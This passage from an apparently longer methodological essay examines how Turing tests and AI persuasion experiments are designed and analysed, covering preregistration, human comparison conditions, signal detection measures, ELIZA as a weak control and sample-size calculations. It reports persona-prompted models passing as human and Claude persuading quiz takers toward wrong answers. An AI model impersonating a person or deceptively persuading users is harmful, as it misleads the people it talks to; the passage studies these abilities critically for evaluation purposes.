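The PNAS experiments followed the same sequence. After choosing the models and the persona prompt in an exploratory study, Jones and Bergen registered six hypotheses. The central one was that the persona-prompted models' win rates would not be significantly below 50 percent, and a stronger one was that they would be significantly above it. The planned tests also covered the models with the minimal prompt and compared the systems with ELIZA. As in 2024, ELIZA had to do significantly worse than chance. The registrations also included the rule described earlier on second encounters with the persona.

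Keeping the two main hypotheses separate made them harder to conflate later, and the paper reports that Llama failed the stronger one among the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen had already analysed the undergraduate results when they ran the Prolific study, so they could have adjusted their criteria to suit Llama, but they tested the same hypotheses again.

They registered a third study with 15-minute games, again on Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the existing persona prompt, and it had a win rate of 59 percent. They had chosen the prompt for its results with older models, so a search for the prompt that suited GPT-5 best can't have inflated this figure. Such a search might even have found a better prompt. The third study also corrected for multiple tests, although the correction has to work in reverse for the central hypothesis, because a high p-value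 favours the model in that test.

### Evidence from psychology and economics

The most striking evidence that committing to a plan in advance changes results comes from a stricter format, the Registered Report. A journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish the paper before anyone knows the results, so the researchers have little to gain from a significant finding and the journal can't reject the paper for lacking one.

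In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

The 96 percent is hard to believe on its own. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need a statistical power of about 96 percent to produce it, and psychology experiments have often had far less. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because nobody randomly assigned researchers to a format. Some may choose Registered Reports to test ideas they doubt or to repeat other people's experiments, and such studies would support their hypotheses less often in any format.

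Ordinary preregistration, with no review of the plan, has a weaker record. Psychology papers that won a badge or prize for preregistration reported positive results about as often as similar papers that were not preregistered (69 percent against 68). Their samples were larger, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and they were more likely to include a calculation of how many participants they needed. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could hide a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size still showed no difference. The researchers also chose whether to preregister, so the comparison can't isolate preregistration's effect.

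Many registrations contain little detail, which is likely one reason for the weak record. Brodeur and colleagues examined randomized trials in economics for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its p-value falls below the cut-off. Registration alone did not reduce those signs, but registration with a detailed analysis plan did. In an AI experiment, a promise to "exclude inattentive participants" would leave researchers mostly free to decide whom to exclude after seeing the data, whereas a rule to drop games with fewer than two messages to each witness would remove that freedom.

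A paper can say that its analyses were preregistered when they were not. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported that new findings from four laboratories had held up unusually well when the laboratories repeated each other's experiments, and they credited practices that included preregistration. The journal Nature Human Behaviour retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the team had not preregistered the analyses behind that main claim, although the paper said it had.

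### What a registration cannot fix

Even a detailed plan can leave the AI system undefined. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model specifications and prompts among the hidden degrees of freedom in these trials, and recommends fixing the exact model version. The 2024 paper recorded that its "gpt-4" was version 0613. The 15-minute study used "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name that OpenAI can point to a newer model at any time, so another team could follow the same plan and test a different model.

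Researchers also depart from their plans, often for good reasons, such as a company withdrawing a model or a server failing. Readers can judge such a change only if the paper mentions it, and *Principles and Guidelines* warns that trial reports often omit deviations. The best remedy is to report both the change and the result the original plan would have given, if it can be calculated. If the change isn't reported, someone has to compare the paper with the registration line by line to find it.

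Preregistration does not prevent mistakes in reporting. The 2024 paper gives two different p-values, 0.482 and 0.424, for the test of whether GPT-4's pass rate differed from 50 percent. The second fits 54 passes in 100 games. Neither is close to significant, so the error does not change the conclusion. Readers can find such errors when the data are shared, and Jones and Bergen published the data, code and full transcripts of the PNAS studies.

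A registered plan can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose the organisers of the 2014 event had publicly registered the 30 percent threshold and the rule that "unsure" counts as a point for the machine. Nobody could have accused them of adjusting the criteria to suit Eugene Goostman. But the threshold would still have rested on a misreading of Turing, and a program could have passed by staying silent.

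Finally, a fresh sample corrects for luck in a prompt search, but the search still determines which combination of model and prompt the researchers test. The PNAS result for GPT-4.5 describes the model with the best prompt that Jones and Bergen tried. With the minimal prompt, its win rate was about half as high.

Jones and Bergen argue that the models' failure with the minimal prompt does not undermine the claim that they pass. They point out that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model with none would fail trivially by admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. But they accept that the failure matters, because it suggests that the models can't easily work out for themselves what will seem human.

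Whether to test the best prompt depends on the purpose. The best prompt helps show whether a fraudster could use the model to impersonate a person, since a fraudster can search for one too, but it is a poor guide to how human the model seems in everyday use.

### The case for exploring first

Some psychologists object that preregistration makes research rigid and leaves no room for unexpected discoveries. The objection partly applies to AI experiments, because nobody can reliably predict which prompt will work. The best prompt, Dragon, was a light edit of the next-best one, mainly adding an instruction to be less informal. Jones and Bergen found that similar edits to other prompts did not help. If they had registered a single untested prompt in 2023, they might have picked the one that reached 6 percent and concluded that GPT-4 was far from passing. That mistake would be dangerous if someone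 used the result to judge what a model could do when misused.

The usual reply is that researchers can explore freely with one set of participants, register predictions based on what they learned, and test those predictions on another set. If they can recruit only once, they can set aside part of the sample until they have finalized the prompt and the analysis. Both approaches leave fewer games for exploration, and a separate second study also takes time. With AI, this delay can be a problem because the model may be replaced before the second study begins.

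A preregistered study can also include exploratory analyses, as long as the paper labels them. The 2024 paper reported that older interrogators were less accurate (p = 0.025) and labeled this an exploratory finding, one of several demographic comparisons. Jones and Bergen looked at age again in all three studies published in PNAS and found no consistent effect.

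## What does comparing the AI with real people add?

The 2024 two-party test included a comparison condition in which people took the AI's place under the same rules. The registered criterion for passing did not depend on the human pass rate. Jones and Bergen expected GPT-4 to pass, but they predicted that real people would be more convincing.

### The 2024 results

Each of the 402 interrogators played one game, and about 100 met each kind of witness. The pass rates were 67 percent for real people, 54 percent for GPT-4, 50 percent for GPT-3.5 and 22 percent for ELIZA.

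Jones and Bergen compared these rates using logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. GPT-4's pass rate was significantly higher than ELIZA's (z = 4.11) and, according to the paper, significantly lower than that of real people (z = 2.42, p = 0.016). The z value is the size of a difference divided by its standard error, and a value above about 1.96 is significant at the usual cut-off.

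The published pass rates don't support the reported significant difference between real people and GPT-4. Those rates correspond to 68 passes in 101 games for people and 54 in 100 for GPT-4, which gives z = 1.93 and p = 0.054, just short of significance. The z of 2.42 published for this difference matches a comparison of people with GPT-3.5, and the 4.11 published for GPT-4 against ELIZA matches a comparison of GPT-3.5 with ELIZA, so both numbers most likely come from the wrong comparison. The error doesn't change the conclusion about ELIZA, because the correct value is even larger (4.54). People's 13-point lead over GPT-4 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 27 points, so they were probably more convincing than GPT-4, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

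Interrogators judged real people to be human only 67 percent of the time. They can only compare a witness with what they expect of people and of machines, and Jones and Bergen suggest that these expectations have shifted. When chatbots were poor, any fluent partner had to be a person, but interrogators who think highly of AI will sometimes mistake a person for a machine. For both real people and the GPT models, the most common reasons for calling a witness a machine were that the witness seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. Among interrogators who met a real person, the more confident ones were less often right.

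The target pass rate is therefore 67 percent, rather than 50 or 100, because a machine that behaved exactly like these human witnesses would be expected to pass at that rate.

### Separating ability from suspicion

A pass rate depends on both how well interrogators can tell people from machines and how readily they say "human". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two.

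The theory treats each conversation as leaving the interrogator with an impression of how human the witness seemed, which we can picture as a point on a scale. Impressions vary from game to game, and for each kind of witness they follow a bell curve. The interrogator says "human" if the impression lies above some threshold. Response bias is a tendency to favour one answer, and it depends on where the threshold lies. The interrogators' ability to discriminate, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impression that people make and the average impression that the machine makes, measured in standard deviations:

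*d′ = z(human pass rate) − z(machine pass rate)*

In this formula, z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the threshold, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. (It is not the test statistic of the same name.) For GPT-4,

*d′ = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34*

A d′ of zero would mean that interrogators could not tell GPT-4 from a person. The usual measure of response bias, c, is the negative of the average of the same two numbers. Here c is −0.27, and its negative sign means that interrogators leaned towards "human".

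We can also estimate how often the same interrogators would be right if they saw a person and the machine side by side and had to choose which was the person. They would be right whenever the person made the more human impression. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single impression, so the expected accuracy is the share of a standard bell curve below d′/√2. For GPT-4 this is about 60 percent.

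| Witness | Pass rate | Average impression relative to the threshold | d′ against people | Implied accuracy side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 67% | +0.44 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | +0.10 | 0.34 | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.44 | 62% |
| ELIZA | 22% | −0.77 | 1.21 | 80% |

GPT-4's pass rate of 54 percent was close to 50 percent because of where the interrogators set their threshold for judging someone human, so it does not mean that GPT-4 was indistinguishable from a person. If the interrogators had been just as able to tell GPT-4 from people but more suspicious, so that only half of the real people passed, GPT-4's pass rate would have fallen to 37 percent. If they had been more trusting and passed 80 percent of real people, it would have risen to 69 percent.

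These figures are rough. With about 100 games per group, the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4's d′ runs from about zero to 0.69, which corresponds to an accuracy between 50 and 69 percent. The calculation assumes that impressions of people and of machines vary equally, which may be wrong, since one prompt tends to produce one character while people differ a lot. It also assumes that all interrogators use the same threshold. If some are much more suspicious than others, pooling their verdicts gives a smaller d′ than a typical interrogator's.

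The side-by-side figure also depends on the assumption that interrogators learn as much about each witness when they question two at once as when they question one. As a crude check, the model predicts 80 percent accuracy for ELIZA, and interrogators in the five-minute PNAS studies chose the person over ELIZA in 77 percent of games. But the prediction can't be applied to a test with different rules, such as the one by Temtsin and colleagues, where interrogators had unlimited time and almost always spotted GPT-4-Turbo.

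When Jones and Bergen published the 2024 test at a conference in June 2025, they added a replication with undergraduates. GPT-4o, using the same prompt, had a pass rate of 77 percent, compared with 71 percent for real people. GPT-4o's result looks like a huge improvement on GPT-4 when measured against a 50 percent mark, but it is six points above the human pass rate. The d′ of −0.19 implies that judges comparing GPT-4o and a person side by side would correctly pick the person 45 percent of the time. GPT-4o's pass rate was high in large part because the students called most witnesses human. The claim in the published abstract is also more careful than in the original: a machine has passed the two-party test "on some interpretations".

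### A human opponent in every game

The three-party test directly measures what the calculation above estimates indirectly. As Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, interrogators know that one witness is a human and the other is an AI. They can't call both human, so a general tendency to answer "human" no longer affects the result.

They also know the base rate, the share of witnesses who are human. In the 2024 test, interrogators knew only that the software would match them with a human or an AI. Many may have assumed even odds, but three of the four groups talked to a machine. Interrogators called almost half of all witnesses human, although only a quarter were. If they had known the true share, they would have had good reason to be more suspicious, and every pass rate would probably have been lower.

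The third change is that every game includes a real person, whom the interrogator can question at the same time and in the same way as the machine. In a two-party test, interrogators have to compare the machine with their own idea of how a person would chat for five minutes. Jones and Bergen argue that the three-party format therefore supports a stronger conclusion. A win rate of 50 percent means that the machine is indistinguishable from a human, at least for these interrogators under these rules, whereas doing well in a two-party test shows only that it is easy to mistake for one.

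The format has drawbacks. Each verdict takes two people's time, whereas a two-party test usually takes only one person's. The win rate depends on how hard the human witness tries, and the machine may win if that person answers every question with "idk". The win rate also doesn't show whether both witnesses seemed human or neither did. People who receive a message from a possible fraudster rarely have a known human to compare the sender with, so the two-party test is closer to their situation. For studying that situation, the pass rate itself is useful, including the part that comes from people's trust.

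### Is the contest fair to the people?

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73 percent in the PNAS studies, so interrogators chose it over the real person almost three times as often as they chose the person. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures humanlikeness only indirectly. Interrogators judge how well a witness fits their idea of a human, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI, and a machine can do better than a person on both counts.

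A rate of 73 percent doesn't mean the two were indistinguishable either. It corresponds to a d′ of −0.86, further from zero than GPT-4's 0.34 in 2024. The conversations contained plenty of information about which participant was human, but the interrogators misread it. Someone who reversed their every choice would have been right 73 percent of the time.

Jones and Bergen anticipate this objection, pointing out that real people also differ in how human they seem, so in a contest between two people, one might win regularly because of their personality or manner. To judge whether 73 percent is outside the human range, researchers would need to know how much win rates vary from person to person. The PNAS studies provide little evidence about that, because each participant was due to be the witness in only four games.

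Jones and Bergen also gave the model a persona they had picked for its earlier results. They gave the human witnesses no persona and no feedback between games, and did not select them for talent. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. A researcher could test this by giving the persona instructions to a random half of the human witnesses.

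In another respect, the rules favour the people. Critics of the Turing test have long objected that the machine has to deceive while the human only has to be honest. A possible remedy is to have both the man and the machine pretend to be a woman, as they do in some passages of Turing's text. Jones and Bergen note that this would make both witnesses deceptive and the interrogator's job probably harder.

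The finding that interrogators picked GPT-4.5 more often than the person still stands, but it compares a carefully prepared model with unprepared people. A win rate above 50 percent means that the model fitted the interrogators' expectations better than those particular opponents did, and it doesn't rank machines against people in general.

### Judges who only read the conversation

Outside the laboratory, people often read exchanges between strangers without taking part. *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (2025, first released in 2024) covers two versions of the Turing test for that situation. In the displaced test, people read the transcript of a finished Turing test and decide whether the witness was human. In the inverted test, a language model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) is the judge.

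The human readers and the AI judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were less accurate than the interrogators who had held the conversations, and their overall accuracy was below chance. All three judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they judged the real people to be human. That comparison somewhat favours the machine, because it compares the best of several AI witnesses with unselected human witnesses.

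Readers judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they judged real people to be human, so simple trust doesn't explain why GPT-4 often fooled them. The researchers could not have ruled out that explanation without the human transcripts. A likely reason for the readers' poor accuracy is that they couldn't ask a follow-up question when an answer seemed odd. The result also suggests that people are worse at spotting AI when they are only scrolling past than in a Turing test, where an alert interrogator chooses the questions.

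### Debating a person or GPT-4

Studies of persuasion need a human comparison for a similar reason. If people change their minds after talking to a chatbot, they might have done the same after talking to a persistent stranger.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 900 Americans on Prolific to a ten-minute typed debate with GPT-4 or with another participant. The software randomly chose the topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and each debater's side. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

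GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent without it. The odds that a participant would end up in greater agreement with the opponent were 81 percent higher, with a 95 percent interval from 26 to 161 percent. Salvi and colleagues calculate that, leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 percent of the time. Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 percent compared with a human opponent, which was not significant (p = 0.30). Human opponents who received the information did no better than those who didn't.

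The paper originally reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive (p = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error, which changed the p-value to 0.07. Only one of the two versions of GPT-4 beat the human opponents significantly, but showing that the versions differ from each other requires a direct comparison, which was inconclusive here.

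The human opponents may not have argued as well as they could. They received a flat payment of about $3.15 for taking part and nothing extra for changing anyone's mind. Many had to defend a position they didn't hold, with four minutes to type an opening argument. Those who received personal information had no extra time to use it. Salvi and colleagues found no sign that arguing against one's own opinion made people less persuasive, and GPT-4 with personal information kept its lead against opponents who believed in their side. But that sample was small, and the interval for the lead ran from 6 to 367 percent.

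In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants tended to move away from their opponent's side and towards the side they had argued. The human opponents were therefore easy to outperform. The experiment also had no group that rated the topic twice without debating, so it can't separate the opponent's influence from the effect of arguing one's own side.

Salvi and colleagues also asked participants whether they thought they had debated a person or an AI. GPT-4 was persuasive even though about three quarters of the participants who debated it recognised it as an AI. Participants who debated a person identified their opponent correctly only 52 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

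### Paying people to persuade

In a second experiment, the human persuaders had an incentive to succeed. The paper first appeared in May 2025 as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The team later revised it and retitled it *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

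The software randomly assigned 888 people to take a quiz alone, with a human persuader or with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. For each question, the software also randomly chose whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

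Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5 percent of the time when Claude tried to persuade them and 59.9 percent when a human did, a difference of 7.6 points (95 percent interval 4.7 to 10.6). A quiz taker who ignored the persuader would choose the promoted answer about half the time, because it was selected at random. Compared with that baseline, human persuaders raised the rate by about 10 points and Claude raised it by about 17.5.

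People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right. When the persuader was truthful, accuracy rose to 82 percent with Claude and 78 percent with a human. When the persuader was deceptive, accuracy fell to 55 percent with Claude and 62 percent with a human.

Paying the human persuaders answers the complaint that they weren't trying, but they still had to type. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14. That difference belongs in a test of what a chatbot can do in practice, because writing quickly is one of the things that make AI persuasion cheap, but it confounds a test of whether Claude has better arguments. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length and argument quality statistically. They found that length no longer predicted persuasion once they accounted for features such as words like "completely" and "definitely".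 That analysis was exploratory, and nobody randomly assigned the length of the messages.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point per question. This was mainly because quiz takers became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer. The human persuaders showed no such decline. Claude's average lead would probably have been larger in a three-question quiz and might have been smaller in a quiz longer than this one.

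In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues reused the results from the earlier human persuaders. On the types of question that both studies shared, DeepSeek reached 62.6 percent and people 59.3 percent (p = 0.073). The quiz takers weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human persuader, because the two groups signed up for different studies. Any difference between the groups could have hidden a real advantage for DeepSeek or made it seem to have one.

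Human comparison conditions also have a newer weakness: the humans may use AI. Both teams banned this, but Salvi and colleagues still discarded and replaced 20 debates in which a participant showed clear signs of using a chatbot or copying text. If they missed any chatbot use, some of the debates counted as human also involved AI.

### Stronger human opponents

The results of such contests vary widely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the two experiments above. On average, people and models were almost equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (interval −0.05 to 0.09). But about three quarters of the variation between the comparisons reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average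 describes few of them well. Five of the 12 tested single written messages from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are weak evidence of how persuasive a current model would be in a live conversation.

Most of the human persuaders in these studies were ordinary people recruited online, which leaves open whether skilled persuaders would beat the AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included laypeople, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000.

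The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. They kept their advantage in a follow-up study, after the experts had practised with a coaching tool against the AI that had beaten them. These conditions answer most of the criticisms of the earlier experiments. The tournament also made the selection more equal, since the researchers picked the best human persuaders much as Jones and Bergen had picked the best prompt.

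## What does testing a deliberately weak system show?

In a three-party test, a machine has an expected win rate of 50 percent if it imitates the human witnesses perfectly, but also if inattentive interrogators pick a witness at random. To tell the two apart, researchers add a condition with a weak system that attentive participants should easily recognise as a machine. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA for this in the 2023 search, the 2024 test and all three PNAS studies.

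### How ELIZA works

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program looks for keywords in what the user types (Weizenbaum, 1966). Each keyword has rules for splitting the sentence into parts and fitting some of them into a ready-made reply. The best-known set of rules, the DOCTOR script, imitates a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them.

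In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user begins with "Men are all alike", and ELIZA replies "In what way?" When the user says that men are always bugging them about something, the word "always" triggers a request for a specific example. When the user says their boyfriend made them come there, ELIZA swaps the pronouns and replies "Your boyfriend made you come here." If ELIZA finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

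The role of therapist hides how little the program does. A therapist can answer a statement with a question without seeming ignorant, and patients assume the question has a purpose, so they supply the understanding themselves. *Can robots make good therapists?* (McBain, 2021) recounts Weizenbaum's alarm at how quickly users became attached to the program. The ELIZA effect is now the name for the tendency to attribute human qualities to very simple systems.

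According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wanted to build a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, not a chatbot, so ELIZA's present use is close to his original purpose. ELIZA also remains available, whereas companies update and withdraw commercial models. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team got the original code running after about 60 years. With the 1966 script, the code reproduced the published conversation in all but two places. Jones and Bergen used a modern Python version based on the same script.

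### What a low win rate rules out

ELIZA serves as a manipulation check, a test, fixed in advance, of whether the experiment can detect a difference known to exist. If all the interrogators in the five-minute PNAS studies had been guessing, ELIZA would have won about half of its 133 games. It won 31, and guessing would produce a result that low less than once in a hundred million experiments. Jones and Bergen's preprint also shows that interrogators facing ELIZA or GPT-4o were right more often when they were more confident, a pattern that guessing would not produce.

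Testing a weak system matters most for results near 50 percent, such as Llama's 45 percent among the undergraduates or GPT-4's 54 percent in 2024, because guessing would produce similar figures. It matters less for GPT-4.5's 73 percent, which is too high to come from guessing. The online game "Human or Not?" had no weak-system condition, and *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* criticises it for not ruling out that players were inattentive.

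The ELIZA check rules out that every interrogator was guessing, but many could have been. Suppose 47 percent of them picked at random and the rest always recognised ELIZA. ELIZA would then win half of the guessers' games and no others, for a win rate of about 23 percent, which is what Jones and Bergen found. With that much guessing, a stronger model that attentive interrogators could detect 60 percent of the time would have a measured detection rate of only 55 percent. The true share of guessers was probably lower, because some attentive interrogators must have misjudged ELIZA too.

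### The same problem in drug trials

Medical researchers face this problem when they try to show that a new drug works as well as an established one. If they find no difference, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US text of an international guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference shows that the trial had this ability, but if researchers find none, they need other evidence that it did.

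A drug trial can include a third group that receives a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a working drug, so a similar result for the new drug is evidence that it works too. In the PNAS studies, comparing ELIZA with the human witnesses serves the same purpose as comparing the established drug with the placebo. The experiment has to detect that difference before anyone can interpret its failure to detect another.

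The guideline also warns that researchers have less reason to prevent mistakes when they hope to find no difference between two treatments. Mistakes such as misclassified outcomes or patients skipping their pills can make the treatments look more alike, which helps these researchers but would count against those hoping to find a difference. In a Turing test, bored interrogators and confusing instructions push a machine's win rate towards 50 percent, so a team that hopes to announce a pass has less reason to prevent them.

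### Large and small differences

The interrogators could detect a large difference, since they picked the person over ELIZA in 77 percent of games. That accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, compared with 0.36 for 60 percent accuracy and 0.18 for 55 percent. The difference they detected is therefore roughly three to six times as large as the differences in dispute.

The check can also succeed in an experiment with too few games to answer its main question. The undergraduates played 108 games against Llama with the persona prompt and picked the person in 55 percent of them. If their true accuracy was 55 percent, a study of that size would have only about a one in four chance of showing that it was significantly above chance. If it was 60 percent, the probability would be about two in three. Sixty games against a system as easy to recognise as ELIZA are almost certain to produce a significant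 result.

Recognising ELIZA may also take a different skill from recognising GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In the 2024 test, interrogators who judged ELIZA to be a machine mostly mentioned unnatural responses and a lack of awareness of the context, while complaints about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly concerned style and personality. Someone who notices that their partner ignores what they type may still miss slightly overdone slang. Jones and Bergen concede that critics can always ask for a more demanding baseline.

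### Adding intermediate systems

A better check uses several systems that range from weak to strong. Drug researchers do something similar when they randomly assign patients to different doses, which can show whether a trial distinguishes a full dose from a half dose as well as from none. In the PNAS studies, the minimally prompted models can serve as the intermediate systems, although Jones and Bergen included them mainly to measure the effect of the prompt.

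Across both five-minute studies, interrogators picked the person in 78 percent of games against GPT-4o and 77 percent against ELIZA. They did so in 65 percent of games against the minimally prompted GPT-4.5 and 62 percent against the minimally prompted Llama. With the two populations combined, the 65 and 62 percent rates are both significantly above chance, so interrogators as a group could detect differences much smaller than the one between ELIZA and a person.

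The evidence is weaker for the most important result, the undergraduates' 55 percent accuracy against Llama with the persona prompt. They were right 72 percent of the time against the minimally prompted GPT-4.5 and 74 percent against the minimally prompted Llama. Their accuracy was not between 55 and 72 percent for any system, so we don't know whether they would have noticed one that was only slightly unconvincing. On Prolific, accuracy against the two minimally prompted models was 58 and 53 percent, and neither figure was significantly above chance.

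The other experiments had no intermediate system. In 2024, GPT-3.5 could have been one, but its pass rate was about the same as GPT-4's, which left only ELIZA. The 15-minute study also relied on ELIZA alone. Jones and Bergen report that ELIZA won 17 percent of its 95 games in that study, so the interrogators could spot a bad chatbot, but without an intermediate system we can't tell how well they could spot a better one. Researchers could create intermediate systems by slightly degrading a convincing model, for example by making it ignore one message in ten.

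### When the weak system isn't the weakest

ELIZA's results cast doubt on the assumption behind a graded series like this, that less capable systems also seem less human. In the PNAS studies, ELIZA's win rate was 23 percent, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 22 percent. In the 2023 search, ELIZA passed in 22 percent of 171 games, more often than the best GPT-3.5 prompt (20 percent) and several GPT-4 prompts.

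Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The four GPT-3.5 prompts listed in the 2023 paper together passed in about 16 percent of 149 games, which is not significantly lower than ELIZA's rate (p ≈ 0.17). Among people playing their first game, the order was reversed, but the samples were small. ELIZA passed in 15 percent of 39 games and the best GPT-3.5 prompt in 26 percent of 19 games.

The PNAS paper also reports that GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either population. This finding of no difference deserves the same suspicion as others, since each study had only 60 to 76 games per system. Combining the two populations gives win rates of 35 percent for GPT-4.5 and 23 percent for ELIZA (p of about 0.03). Although unplanned, this comparison suggests that GPT-4.5 was somewhat more convincing and that each study was too small to show it. The two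 persona-prompted models clearly beat ELIZA in both populations (p < 0.001), so the ELIZA effect alone can't explain their success.

It is still surprising that a 1960s program did as well as GPT-4o, which can write fluently about almost anything, but the interrogators' reasons help explain it. One was completely confident that ELIZA was human because it seemed like a "typical confused person". Another noticed that the real person was trying to help and ELIZA wasn't, and reasoned that AI doesn't know how to be unhelpful. Others said that ELIZA was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. But in one game, the interrogator picked ELIZA because the real person seemed too hostile to be human. In the 2023 search, some players thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model.

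These interrogators were comparing the witness with the AI systems they knew, which are talkative and eager to help. GPT-4o with a minimal prompt fits that description, but ELIZA doesn't. ELIZA also asks vague questions, which give it few chances to say something false. As with GPT-4.5's wins over real people, the result depended on how well the witness fit the interrogators' expectations, and intelligence is only part of that fit. Jones and Bergen see ELIZA's wins as partial support for the old objection that people are poor judges of intelligence, but they note that many of the mistaken judgments involved quite elaborate reasoning.

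An interrogator who argues that ELIZA is too rude to be a machine has read its messages, which is partly reassuring for the manipulation check. But such arguments also mean that researchers can't assume a system is weak because it is old or simple. They have to test it on the people they are recruiting, whose ideas about AI may have changed since the last experiment.

### ELIZA as a control in a therapy trial

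Researchers studying therapy chatbots have used ELIZA differently, more like a placebo. It gives users a conversation without the treatment being tested.

Woebot is a chatbot that guides users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 students to use Woebot for two weeks or to a control group that only received information. Depression fell further in the Woebot group, by about 0.44 standard deviations according to a later review, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial could not show what had reduced depression, which may have been the exercises or just typing about one's feelings to something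 that replies.

In 2023, Eltahawy, Essig, Myszkowski and Trub compared Woebot with a journaling app, educational reading about depression, and ELIZA. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports that they recruited 120 students who described themselves as anxious or depressed, and used the same questionnaires as the earlier Woebot study. On average, participants improved over the two weeks, and the four groups did not differ significantly.

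The trial may have been too small to show whether the therapy exercises add anything to a simple conversation. If Woebot had beaten the reading material but not ELIZA, the result would have pointed to conversation as the active ingredient. But Woebot did no better than the reading material either, and on depression that was the one difference the 2017 trial gave researchers reason to expect. The new trial may have been unable to detect a difference of that size. Only 65 people completed it, with 14 to 18 in each group, and a trial with groups that small has less than a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. The FDA guideline also names depression and anxiety among the conditions for which drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo.

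In a secondary analysis of each group's change over time, ELIZA's users improved significantly on all four outcomes, while Woebot's users improved significantly only on anxiety. The direct comparison between the groups found no difference, so this analysis doesn't show that ELIZA worked better.

ELIZA may not be an inactive placebo, because its questions encourage people to describe what is bothering them, which could itself help. The guideline describes a similar problem with skin creams, where the cream without the drug may have some benefit. Comparing the creams with and without the drug still measures what the drug adds, but not the total benefit of using the product. If Woebot and ELIZA were equally good, both might still be better than nothing, and testing that would require an untreated group.

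Eltahawy and colleagues argue that before developers market a chatbot as equivalent to psychotherapy, they should show that it works at least as well as existing therapies, not just better than no treatment. Their own result applies to Woebot, an older kind of product that has since been withdrawn. It followed a script, as did most therapy chatbots studied before the American Psychoanalytic Association published *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* A trial of a therapy chatbot based on a language model could still use ELIZA as a control if it also included a comparison that had reliably shown a difference in earlier trials.

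## How many participants and conversations are enough?

The trial that compared Woebot with ELIZA would have had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the earlier Woebot trial, even if nobody had dropped out. Researchers can calculate this chance before they recruit anyone.

### Telling skill from guessing

The simplest case is a three-party Turing test in which researchers want to know whether interrogators do better than chance. They choose a cut-off for significance, the power they want, and the smallest true accuracy, *p*, that they want to be able to detect. The number of independent games they need is

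*n = [(z₁ × 0.5 + z₂ × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²*

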